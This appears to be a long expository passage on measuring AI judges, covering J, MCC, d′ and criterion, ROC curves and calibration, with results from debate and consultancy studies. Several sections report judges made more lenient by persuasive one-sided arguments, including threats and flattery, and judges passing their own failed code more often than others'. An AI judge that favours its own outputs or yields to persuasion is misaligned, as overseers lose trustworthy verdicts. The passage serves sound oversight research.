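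The usual objection to MCC is that it depends on the dataset as well as the judge. When Baygin and colleagues held TPR and TNR fixed and made positive cases rarer, MCC fell from 0.70 to 0.07 and kappa fell similarly, while balanced accuracy stayed at 85%.

Chicco and colleagues accept this point. They describe two published classifiers tested on different data. One has a TPR and TNR of 70% and an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set. The other has a TPR and TNR of 80% but an MCC of 0.3, because 5% of its cases are positive. Choosing by MCC would select the worse classifier, so Chicco and colleagues recommend J for comparisons across datasets.

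They also show that J is a better measure than MCC of how far a classifier is from guessing. If a student copies the correct answers to a quarter of the questions on a yes/no exam and guesses the rest, the student's J is 0.25 on average, regardless of how many of the correct answers are "yes" and how often the student guesses "yes". MCC can be higher or lower than 0.25, depending on both.

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 metrics on 156 simulated datasets that differed in prevalence. Metrics that depended less on prevalence ranked the same set of models more consistently. The most consistent was the area under the ROC curve, which covers every possible verdict threshold and so needs scores from the judge, not just yes/no verdicts. Li also argues that a good classifier doesn't always need high precision, because precision depends on the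 population as well as the classifier. The simulations were bound to favor metrics like J to some extent, since they changed prevalence and held the relationships in the data fixed. Li did not test which metric finds the judge that needs the fewest verdicts to compare models at a known prevalence.

J and MCC can also rank classifiers differently on real data. Chicco and colleagues tested four classifiers on gene data from 62 people, most of whom had colon cancer, and the one that ranked first on J ranked last on MCC.

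One-sided advocacy made the judge more lenient on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and raised its MCC from 0.24 to 0.36, while J barely moved. If the judge's rates held for other models with about 60% correct answers, the more lenient judge would need less than half as many verdicts to detect a small difference between them. That would help with ranking models but not with deciding which individual answers to reward, because the judge would still accept 70% of the wrong ones.

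### When the judge treats models differently

All of these calculations assume that the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model. Collot and colleagues list this among the limitations of their analysis. If the judge's FPR is higher by e for model 2 than for model 1, while its TPR is the same for both, the measured difference becomes

J × d + (share of model 2's answers that are wrong) × e

where J is the judge's value for model 1. The added term can be larger than the true difference, and it doesn't depend on the judge favoring anyone. It is enough for one model to make mistakes that are harder to spot.

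Zhou and colleagues found that judges have more trouble catching the mistakes of stronger models. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap isn't simply a result of the stronger model failing on harder questions. Weaker models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while those by stronger models followed consistently from an early mistake. The gap may be partly due to the judge and the stronger model both being Qwen models, but almost all the judges showed a similar decline in all three subject areas.

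The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose this judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, and each model is correct half of the time. The judge would accept 63.5% of the weaker model's answers and 89% of the stronger model's, a gap of more than 25 points even though the models are equally accurate. The stronger model, whose mistakes are subtler, would still be far ahead if only 45% of its answers were correct.

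TPR can also differ between models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges read each agent's whole sequence of actions and decided whether it completed its task. The judges recognized 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of the sequences, but only 18%, 36% and 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop, since longer sequences may also involve harder tasks.

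An agent that succeeds by longer routes could therefore score lower than a worse one. For example, if the judge whose TPR fell from 88% to 36% has an FPR of 10%, it accepts about 49% of attempts by an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks, always by a short route. It accepts only about 41% of attempts by an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks but takes a long route in half of its successes.

Hiding the agents' names from the judge would not prevent this, because the errors depend on what the agents did. Ameur and colleagues point out that running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help either. With three independent votes, the same judge would accept 96% of the short successes and 30% of the long ones, which widens the gap in acceptance rates.

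### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge may also have a different FPR for its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's work against yes/no criteria. For programming, each criterion was whether the code passed a hidden test. When the code had failed the test, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own code with how often it wrongly passed code by models from other families.

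Most judges were more lenient towards their own code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. We can't work out how far a comparison will be off from the ratio alone, because the measured gap depends on the difference between the two FPRs. A rise from 0.5% to 10% and a rise from 4% to 80% are both 20-fold, but the second would distort scores much more.

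On a benchmark of simple instruction-following, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant preference for themselves. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted model scores by up to 10 points. HealthBench has no objective answer key for these verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, including two Qwen models whose answers were the weakest.

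Some measured self-preference may have little to do with a model favoring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds difficult, and that it is also likely to judge answers to those questions poorly. They repeated earlier experiments in which a judge chose between its own wrong answer and a better one, but replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the original experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

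For someone choosing a judge, the size of the error matters more than its cause. A judge that can't detect its own mistakes will inflate its own score, whether the cause is a bias toward its own writing or an inability to answer the question. In both cases, its FPR is higher on its own answers than on those of a model that fails on different questions, and a single balanced accuracy for all models doesn't show this difference.

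Collot and colleagues recommend including responses from several models in the labeled set. Researchers also need to calculate TPR and TNR separately for each model to check whether the error rates are stable. This takes many labels, because with 50 wrong answers from a model and a TNR near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 points.

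## How can a better judge be told from a more lenient one?

A judge's balanced accuracy can fall just because the judge becomes more lenient, even if it still tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Signal detection theory gives each judge one number for this ability, called discrimination, and another for leniency.

### Evidence and thresholds

The theory assumes that a judge who reads an answer gets some amount of evidence that it is correct. Correct answers produce more evidence on average, but a wrong program can look neater than a correct one. A plot of the evidence for many answers would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct answers further to the right. The judge accepts every answer whose evidence is above a threshold. The TPR is the share of the curve for correct answers that is above the threshold, and the FPR is the same share for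 wrong answers. A more lenient judge has a lower threshold, which raises both rates, whereas a better judge has curves that are further apart.

In the simplest version, both curves are normal distributions with the same spread. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. It is zero for a neutral judge and negative for a lenient one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, gives the usual formulas:

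d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × (z(TPR) + z(FPR))

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16% has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Some studies reverse the sign of c, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where a negative c means the judge is inclined to reject.

The table shows one judge with a d′ of 1.5 at three thresholds.

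| Threshold | c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +1.0 | 40% | 4% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Lenient | −1.0 | 96% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Moving from the neutral threshold to the lenient one lowers balanced accuracy by 9 points and raises accuracy by 8, while discrimination stays the same. Balanced accuracy is highest at the neutral threshold because it weights correct and incorrect answers equally. Accuracy is highest when the threshold c equals −ln(s / (1 − s)) / d′, where s is the share of answers that are correct. For this pool that value is −0.92, which is close to the lenient judge's threshold.

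The theory describes verdicts but not what produced them. If an advocate's argument made every answer look better by the same amount, the judge would give the same verdicts as if it had lowered its threshold.

### Why J and d′ disagree about Opus

The table below applies the formulas to three of the pairings in the debate experiments, using the rates Elasky and colleagues published. It leaves out consultancy for the weakest pairing, as before.

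| Debater and judge | Format | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Answer-only | 0.25 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
| | Consultancy | 0.26 | 1.20 | −1.13 |
| | Debate | 0.52 | 2.28 | −1.06 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Answer-only | 0.29 | 1.15 | −0.95 |
| | Consultancy | 0.34 | 1.39 | −0.97 |
| | Debate | 0.62 | 2.12 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Answer-only | 0.46 | 1.25 | −0.17 |
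| | Debate | 0.46 | 1.38 | −0.51 |

Measured by J, consultancy appears to have made no difference to the Opus judge's discrimination, while d′ nearly doubled. The judge became much more lenient by either analysis, but the two metrics assume different effects of leniency alone on its verdicts.

Under consultancy, the judge accepted 33 of 47 wrong answers. If its d′ had stayed at 0.63 while its threshold fell enough to accept that many, it would have accepted about 63 of the 72 correct answers, and J would have dropped to 0.18. It actually accepted 69 correct answers, about six more, so its discrimination improved as measured by d′.

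If the distributions for correct and wrong answers were flat rectangles of equal width, J would stay constant as the threshold moved through their overlap, because lowering it would let in equal shares of the correct and wrong answers. With bell curves, when an already lenient judge becomes more lenient, the answers it newly accepts include a larger share of all the wrong answers than of all the correct ones, so J falls.

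The bell curves may also differ in width. In that case, all the thresholds available to one judge lie on a straight line:

z(TPR) = a + slope × z(FPR)

The slope is the spread of the evidence for wrong answers divided by the spread for correct answers. The d′ formula assumes a slope of 1. The two Opus results lie on a line with a slope of 1.7. If the evidence varied 1.7 times as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, consultancy changed only the judge's threshold.

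The little evidence on these spreads points the other way. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small language models answer factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. With slopes like these, d′ would understate the benefit of consultancy. But small models answering factual questions may be a poor guide to how Opus 4.5 judges grid puzzles.

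The sample is also too small to settle the matter. The consultancy estimate depends heavily on the three correct answers that the judge rejected. If the judge had rejected two, d′ would have been 1.38, and if it had rejected four, 1.06. Three rejections in 72 are compatible with a true TPR from 88% to 99%, or a d′ from 0.66 to 1.84, even if we treat the FPR as exact. The lower end is almost the same as the answer-only result.

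If a judge accepts every correct answer, d′ is infinite. This happened in the Gemini pairing, where the judge accepted all 75 correct answers after debate. A common remedy is to add half an acceptance and half a rejection to each row of the table, which gives a d′ of 3.2. With the same rates and ten times as many answers, the remedy would give 4.0, so the corrected d′ depends partly on sample size.

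Some comparisons don't depend on the shape of the ROC curves. In the Opus pairing, debate raised TPR and lowered FPR relative to consultancy. A change of threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so it can't explain this result. Compared with answer-only judging, debate raised TPR from 65% to 99% and FPR only from 40% to 47%. A change of threshold could explain this only if the z-transformed ROC curve had a slope of about 11.

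The change for Qwen3-4B looks mostly like leniency. Its criterion fell by 0.34, about five standard errors, while its d′ rose by 0.13, about one standard error.

### The ROC curve and its area

If a judge gives each answer a score, we can plot its TPR against its FPR at every threshold. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve runs from accepting nothing to accepting everything. A more lenient threshold moves the judge along the same curve, whereas a judge that discriminates better has a higher curve. A judge that guesses stays on the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR.

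The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. As Li explains, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose four correct answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUC is the standard normal probability of a value below d′/√2. A d′ of 1.5 then gives an AUC of 0.86, whatever the threshold.

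Verdicts without confidence scores give only one point on the ROC curve. Software will still calculate an AUC by joining that point to the two corners with straight lines, but the result equals balanced accuracy.

Two judges can have the same AUC and suit different purposes. Suppose both have an AUC of 0.86, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of 0.6. At an FPR of 10%, the second judge is better because it accepts 68% of correct answers and the first accepts 59%. At an FPR of 60%, the first is better, accepting 96% compared with 92%. Critics cited by Li also argue that some parts of the curve describe thresholds nobody would use, so some researchers measure only the area over a range that matters to them.

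The statistician David Hand made a more fundamental objection in 2009. Choosing a threshold implies a view about how bad a wrong acceptance is compared with a wrong rejection. If we assume that each threshold is the best one for some ratio of these costs, AUC averages the losses over many cost ratios. Hand showed that the weight of each ratio depends on the judge's scores. AUC would then compare two judges using different assumptions about costs, even though the costs depend on how people use the verdicts. This is a strong objection to using AUC to measure expected loss, but AUC is still the probability of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one.

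### Comparing protocols at the same acceptance rate

Researchers can compare protocols at one acceptance rate instead of averaging over thresholds. They rank the answers by the judge's score under each protocol, accept a fixed share, such as the top 60%, and count how many of those are correct. If both protocols use the same answers, their tables of verdicts have the same row and column totals. The number of correct answers accepted then determines every other cell, so accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1, kappa and MCC all rank the protocols in the same order.

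When the pools contain different shares of correct answers, matching the FPR makes more sense than matching the acceptance rate, because the acceptance rate will differ even if the judge treats each kind of answer as before. Matching the FPR requires enough labeled wrong answers to set the threshold. With the 47 wrong answers in the Opus pairing, the threshold for a 10% FPR would depend on the four or five that scored highest. Ideally, researchers should choose the threshold on separate data.

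Without scores, we can still check whether a more lenient protocol does better than accepting extra answers at random. The Opus judge rejected 25 correct and 28 wrong answers when it saw no argument. Under consultancy, it accepted a net 22 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones. Accepting 36 of the 53 rejected answers at random would have added about 17 correct and 19 wrong ones, so consultancy did better than chance. But the judge may have been less confident in rejecting the correct answers than the wrong ones. If so, a lower threshold would have recovered many of the correct answers without an advocate. We would need the judge's scores for those 53 answers to find out.

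### Getting scores from a language model

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the judge how confident it is. A confidence of 0.9 in "correct" becomes a score of 0.9, and the same confidence in "incorrect" becomes 0.1. The judges in the debate experiments stated a confidence, and Elasky and colleagues released their saved outputs, so it may be possible to draw these curves for the judges' verdicts. However, if a judge reports 0.95 or 0.99 almost every time, its confidence adds little information to its yes-or-no verdict.

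Another option is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" when it gives its verdict. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities distinguished a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than stated confidence did. But if a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may settle the verdict and push the probability close to 0 or 1. Some developers also don't give users access to these probabilities.

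Researchers can also run the judge several times on each answer and use the fraction of runs in which it accepts as the score. Ten runs give 11 possible scores but take ten times the compute. This works poorly for very consistent judges, because nearly all answers would score 0 or 1.

Protocols should use the same scoring method and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15 and the criterion changed, but accuracy fell, from 59% to 34% for one model. AUC rose because the scores were more spread out, not because the models knew more.

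### What experiments with AI judges have found

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured d′ and c for judges given one-sided arguments. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without a short explanation arguing that the answer was right. Of the 180 answers, 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. The table shows the effect of an ordinary explanation on average and for three individual judges.

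| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 77% → 87% | 58% → 70% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39% → 76% | 33% → 73% | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 81% → 95% | 58% → 90% | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% → 83% | 72% → 62% | +0.04 | +0.50 |

On average, the judges became more lenient, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, even though the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 13 points. Individual judges differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more lenient. InternVL3.5-8B's J fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and leniency accounts for most of that drop, since it alone would have lowered J to 0.09.

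Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and flattery, had about the same average effect as plain ones. Generic text that didn't support any particular answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges therefore seem to have responded to support for the specific answer, not just to extra text. Cai and colleagues also found that judges could be misled on questions they could answer themselves. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy on their own, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

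The experiment is less conclusive about discrimination than about leniency. The 95% interval for the average change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, twice as wide as the interval for c. Without an explanation, the average rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5, so a substantial change could have gone undetected.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) explains that d′ is harder to measure than c because its standard error is exactly twice as large when the samples of correct and wrong items are independent. The study tested verifiers that look for errors in written reasoning, using 15 combinations of model and wording. Showing them the context of an earlier audit made them more lenient in all 15, and 13 of these shifts toward leniency remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in d′ remained significant, although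 13 of the 15 estimates were positive.

Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations. In three examples, the share of flawed solutions that the verifiers caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while the share of sound solutions they wrongly flagged fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points. Greater leniency alone can produce this pattern in a judge that starts out stricter than neutral, so higher balanced accuracy doesn't prove that a judge has become better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

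Instructions also change a judge's leniency. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts of four safety judges, and at least 99% of those changes were towards leniency. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average but d′ by only 0.16. Mentioning a base rate moved c by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. In five of six model families, the versions without post-training underweighted the stated base rate, while the post-trained versions overweighted it. A judge told that most answers are correct could therefore become more lenient than that information justifies.

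Such changes can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult exam questions. The judges could see the reference answers, and their accuracy averaged 96.5%, with little difference between prompts. But wrong acceptances made up 81% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a detailed one. Most of the labels came from agreement among the judges, which makes the accuracy figure less reliable. The share of errors that are wrong acceptances also depends on how many answers are wrong, so it isn't a direct measure of the criterion.

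Making a judge stricter can make it miss better answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare pairs of answers and allowed it to declare a tie. When two answers met the same requirements, a strict prompt reduced how often it preferred one of them from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the strict prompt also reduced how often it recognized the better answer, from 94% to 50%. The prompt may have raised the judge's threshold for declaring a preference, weakened its discrimination (its ability to tell better answers from worse ones), or both. Usami and colleagues point out that two prompts aren't enough to tell. They argue that a claim of unchanged discrimination should be supported by testing whether the two values are equivalent within a margin set in advance, not just by the lack of a significant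 difference.

### Psychometric models of judges

Researchers who design educational tests use similar models to separate the difficulty of a question from how well it distinguishes between students. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied one of these models to seven AI judges that rated text or images. It gives each item a hidden quality θ, and the probability that a judge gives it a rating of at least k is

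1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

A larger α means that small differences in quality change the ratings more sharply, and lower values of βₖ mean that the judge gives high ratings more easily. α and βₖ resemble d′ and c, but work for ratings with more than two levels. Choi and colleagues then compare the estimated qualities with those from human ratings. If the two sets cover a similar range but one is shifted, they conclude that the judge distinguishes quality as broadly as people do but is more lenient or stricter.

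*Rating the Raters* (2026) and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) use Rasch models, which estimate how severe each rater is. The second paper applies one to 17 open-weight judges of news summaries. The basic Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally good at telling good work from bad, so its severity term measures leniency but cannot show which judge is better.

These models estimate an item's quality from the ratings themselves. If a persuasive argument makes a judge rate a wrong answer highly, the model can overestimate the answer's quality, so researchers still need trusted labels to detect the mistake.

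Reliability statistics calculated without labels have a similar limitation. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only the set of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore recommends using trusted labels to report how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be an obvious first step.

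## What do calibration and probability scores add?

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how sure a judge is, because the judge accepts an answer whether it gives it a 55% or a 99% chance of being correct. Probabilities are most useful when they are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct. A developer could then accept answers rated above 95%, send doubtful ones to a person, and recalculate the probabilities when the share of correct answers changes.

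### Three scores for probabilities

Let p be the probability that the judge gives to an answer being correct, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for all three of the usual scores:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = −average of ln(probability given to the true label)

expected calibration error (ECE) = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average p − fraction correct|

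To calculate the ECE, researchers sort the answers into probability bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average probability in each bin with the fraction of its answers that are correct. The result depends somewhat on the bins. When Baygin and colleagues simulated 5,000 predictions that were calibrated by construction, the ECE was 0.013 with 10 bins and 0.019 with 20.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, and they differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. In the debate experiments, the gpt-oss judge accepted a faulty program with a stated confidence of 0.99. That verdict has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.6. At a confidence of 0.999, the Brier score would barely change, but the log loss would rise to 6.9.

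The Opus verdicts show what each score rewards. After one-sided advocacy, the judge accepted 102 of the 119 answers, of which 69 were correct, and rejected the other 17, of which 3 were correct. The table shows how these verdicts score under three hypothetical sets of probabilities.

| Probability that the answer is correct | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 if accepted, 0.05 if rejected | 0.253 | 0.275 | 0.942 |
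| 0.605 for every answer | 0 | 0.239 | 0.671 |
| 0.676 if accepted, 0.176 if rejected | 0 | 0.208 | 0.606 |

The overconfident judge in the top row could improve all three scores by reporting the share correct, 60.5%, for every answer. It would then be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would no longer distinguish between answers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average every day.

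The ECE is zero in both lower rows, so it doesn't measure how well a judge tells answers apart. The Brier score and log loss do, and both are better in the bottom row. They are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. A judge with calibrated, informative probabilities therefore can't improve its expected score on either metric by reporting the share correct for every answer instead.

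The Brier score still depends on the pool. A judge that always reports the share correct, s, has a Brier score of s(1 − s), which is 0.25 on an evenly split pool and 0.09 on a pool with 90% correct answers. A score of 0.10 is thus good on the first pool and worse than useless on the second. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models' forecasts on prediction-market questions, also reports a Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over always reporting the base rate:

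Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (s(1 − s))

One-sided advocacy, in the bottom row of the table, has a skill score of 0.13, compared with 0.06 for the same judge's answer-only verdicts calibrated in the same way, and 0.38 for debate. One-sided advocacy therefore roughly doubled the answer-only skill score, even though J only rose from 0.25 to 0.26. For yes/no verdicts with calibrated probabilities, the skill score equals the square of the MCC, so a change in the acceptance rate can affect the skill score just as it affects the MCC.

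A judge can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Baygin and colleagues halved or doubled the log-odds of their calibrated predictions, making the predictions too cautious or too extreme. The AUC stayed at 0.825 and accuracy at 76.9%, but the ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.106 with halving and 0.094 with doubling.

### Adjusting probabilities for a different pool

Suppose a calibrated judge gives an answer a probability of 0.80 on a pool with 60.5% correct answers. On a pool with only 30% correct answers, the same evidence should lead to a lower probability. The adjustment uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

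new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They fall from 0.605/0.395, or 1.53, to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The judge's odds of 4 become 4 × 0.43/1.53, or about 1.12, which is a probability of 0.53. An answer is now more likely correct than wrong only if its original rating was above 0.78.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. With prior odds of 1.53, a calibrated rating of 0.80 means the judge gives this rating to correct answers about 2.6 times as often as to wrong ones. The adjustment keeps that ratio and replaces the prior odds, so it is valid only under label shift, when the judge rates correct answers and wrong answers as it did before.

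A one-sided argument breaks this condition because it changes how the judge rates both correct and incorrect answers. In the Opus experiment, 60.5% of answers were correct with and without the argument, so the formula would not change any probability. But without an argument, 71% of accepted answers and 47% of rejected ones were correct, while after consultancy the figures were 68% and 18%. A developer who had calibrated the judge without an argument would give an answer rejected after consultancy a 47% chance of being correct, when its real chance was 18%.

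A change of task can also break the condition. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight small models judge answers to eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarization. For each judge, they fitted a correction to its probabilities on one task and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations. One version of the correction also adjusted for the share of correct answers in the new task, estimated from the judge's ratings of unlabeled answers.

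In a simulated label shift that lowered the share correct by 25 points, this adjustment lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true shares would have lowered it to 0.173. On real changes of task, the adjusted probabilities had a Brier score 0.023 higher than the judge's raw probabilities and were worse in about half of the combinations. Without the adjustment, the fitted correction lowered the raw Brier score by 0.052 on average. The difference in share correct between two tasks also only weakly predicted whether a correction would carry over.

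Using 16 labels from the new task helped much more. Afrin and Shihab used them for temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every rating by one constant. A constant of 2, for example, turns 0.95 into 0.81. This lowered the Brier score by 0.171 and made it worse in only 9% of combinations. The judges had at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger judges, and each task had only 40 answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model tested, a similar correction based on 16 labels from the new task also improved the Brier score, while corrections from another task made it worse on average.

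### Confidence under debate and consultancy

Michael and colleagues asked their human judges for a probability after every round. They ranked judges by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. Higher scores were better, and a judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would score −1.

Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between humans and −1.24 in consultancies with a human, although 74% of their consultancy verdicts were right. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the per-round penalty lowered the consultancy average by about 0.2. Without it, these judges would have scored about the same as someone who always reported 50%. They scored this low despite their accuracy because confident mistakes reduce the log score sharply. Compared with reporting 50%, one mistake at 95% confidence cancels the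 gain from more than three right verdicts at the same confidence.

The ECE of the final verdicts was 0.11 in debates between humans and 0.17 in consultancies with a human. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, it was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies, so debate alone did not guarantee better calibration. Judges were overconfident in every setting when they reported confidence of 90% or more. Below that level, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

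In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges also had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues read this as better calibration, but the Brier score also falls when judges are right more often, and accuracy was 10 points higher in debate. Their test of discarding uncertain verdicts is easier to interpret in practice. When judges read a debate without taking part, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. At every confidence cutoff, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

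Human judges in these debates were underconfident, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol when it judged the same transcripts. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it sometimes reversed its verdict and was more than 98% confident both times.

The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence before and after each session, which makes each protocol's effect easier to see. Debate lowered the judges' Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, well above the 0.25 that a judge would get by always reporting 50%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in consultancy, so the increase came mainly from confidence that no longer matched how often judges were right.

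Rahman and colleagues also calculated how far judges' confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a right verdict as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. Debate moved judges about 15 points towards the truth, whether their views were mainstream or skeptical. Consultancy moved mainstream judges 12.6 points away from the truth and skeptical judges 6.9 points towards it, though the skeptical judges' shift could be chance.

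They conclude that debate ties confidence to correctness, while consultancy tends to raise confidence whether or not the judge is right. The difference is one of degree, since mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer gained 20.0 points of confidence in consultancy and still gained 9.9 in debate. Judges were overconfident overall after both protocols, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

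### Overconfidence in AI judges

AI judges are often overconfident even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The table shows four of these models. Its last column gives the Brier score each would have had if it had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

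| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same accuracy and ECE, but DeepSeek-R1's lower Brier score suggests that its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Of the 14 judges, only these two had better Brier scores than they would have had by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence.

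Temperature scaling, which divides a judge's log-odds by a single constant fitted on separate labeled items, can remove much of this overconfidence. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open judge model on several public benchmarks and found that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 points. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.06. Accuracy stayed the same because the division never moves a probability across 0.5. The correction can't help a judge whose verdicts are no better than chance, because its confidence can't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

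Calibration also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. The average error across bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability for one answer averaged 0.98, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Token probabilities this extreme can still help rank answers, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

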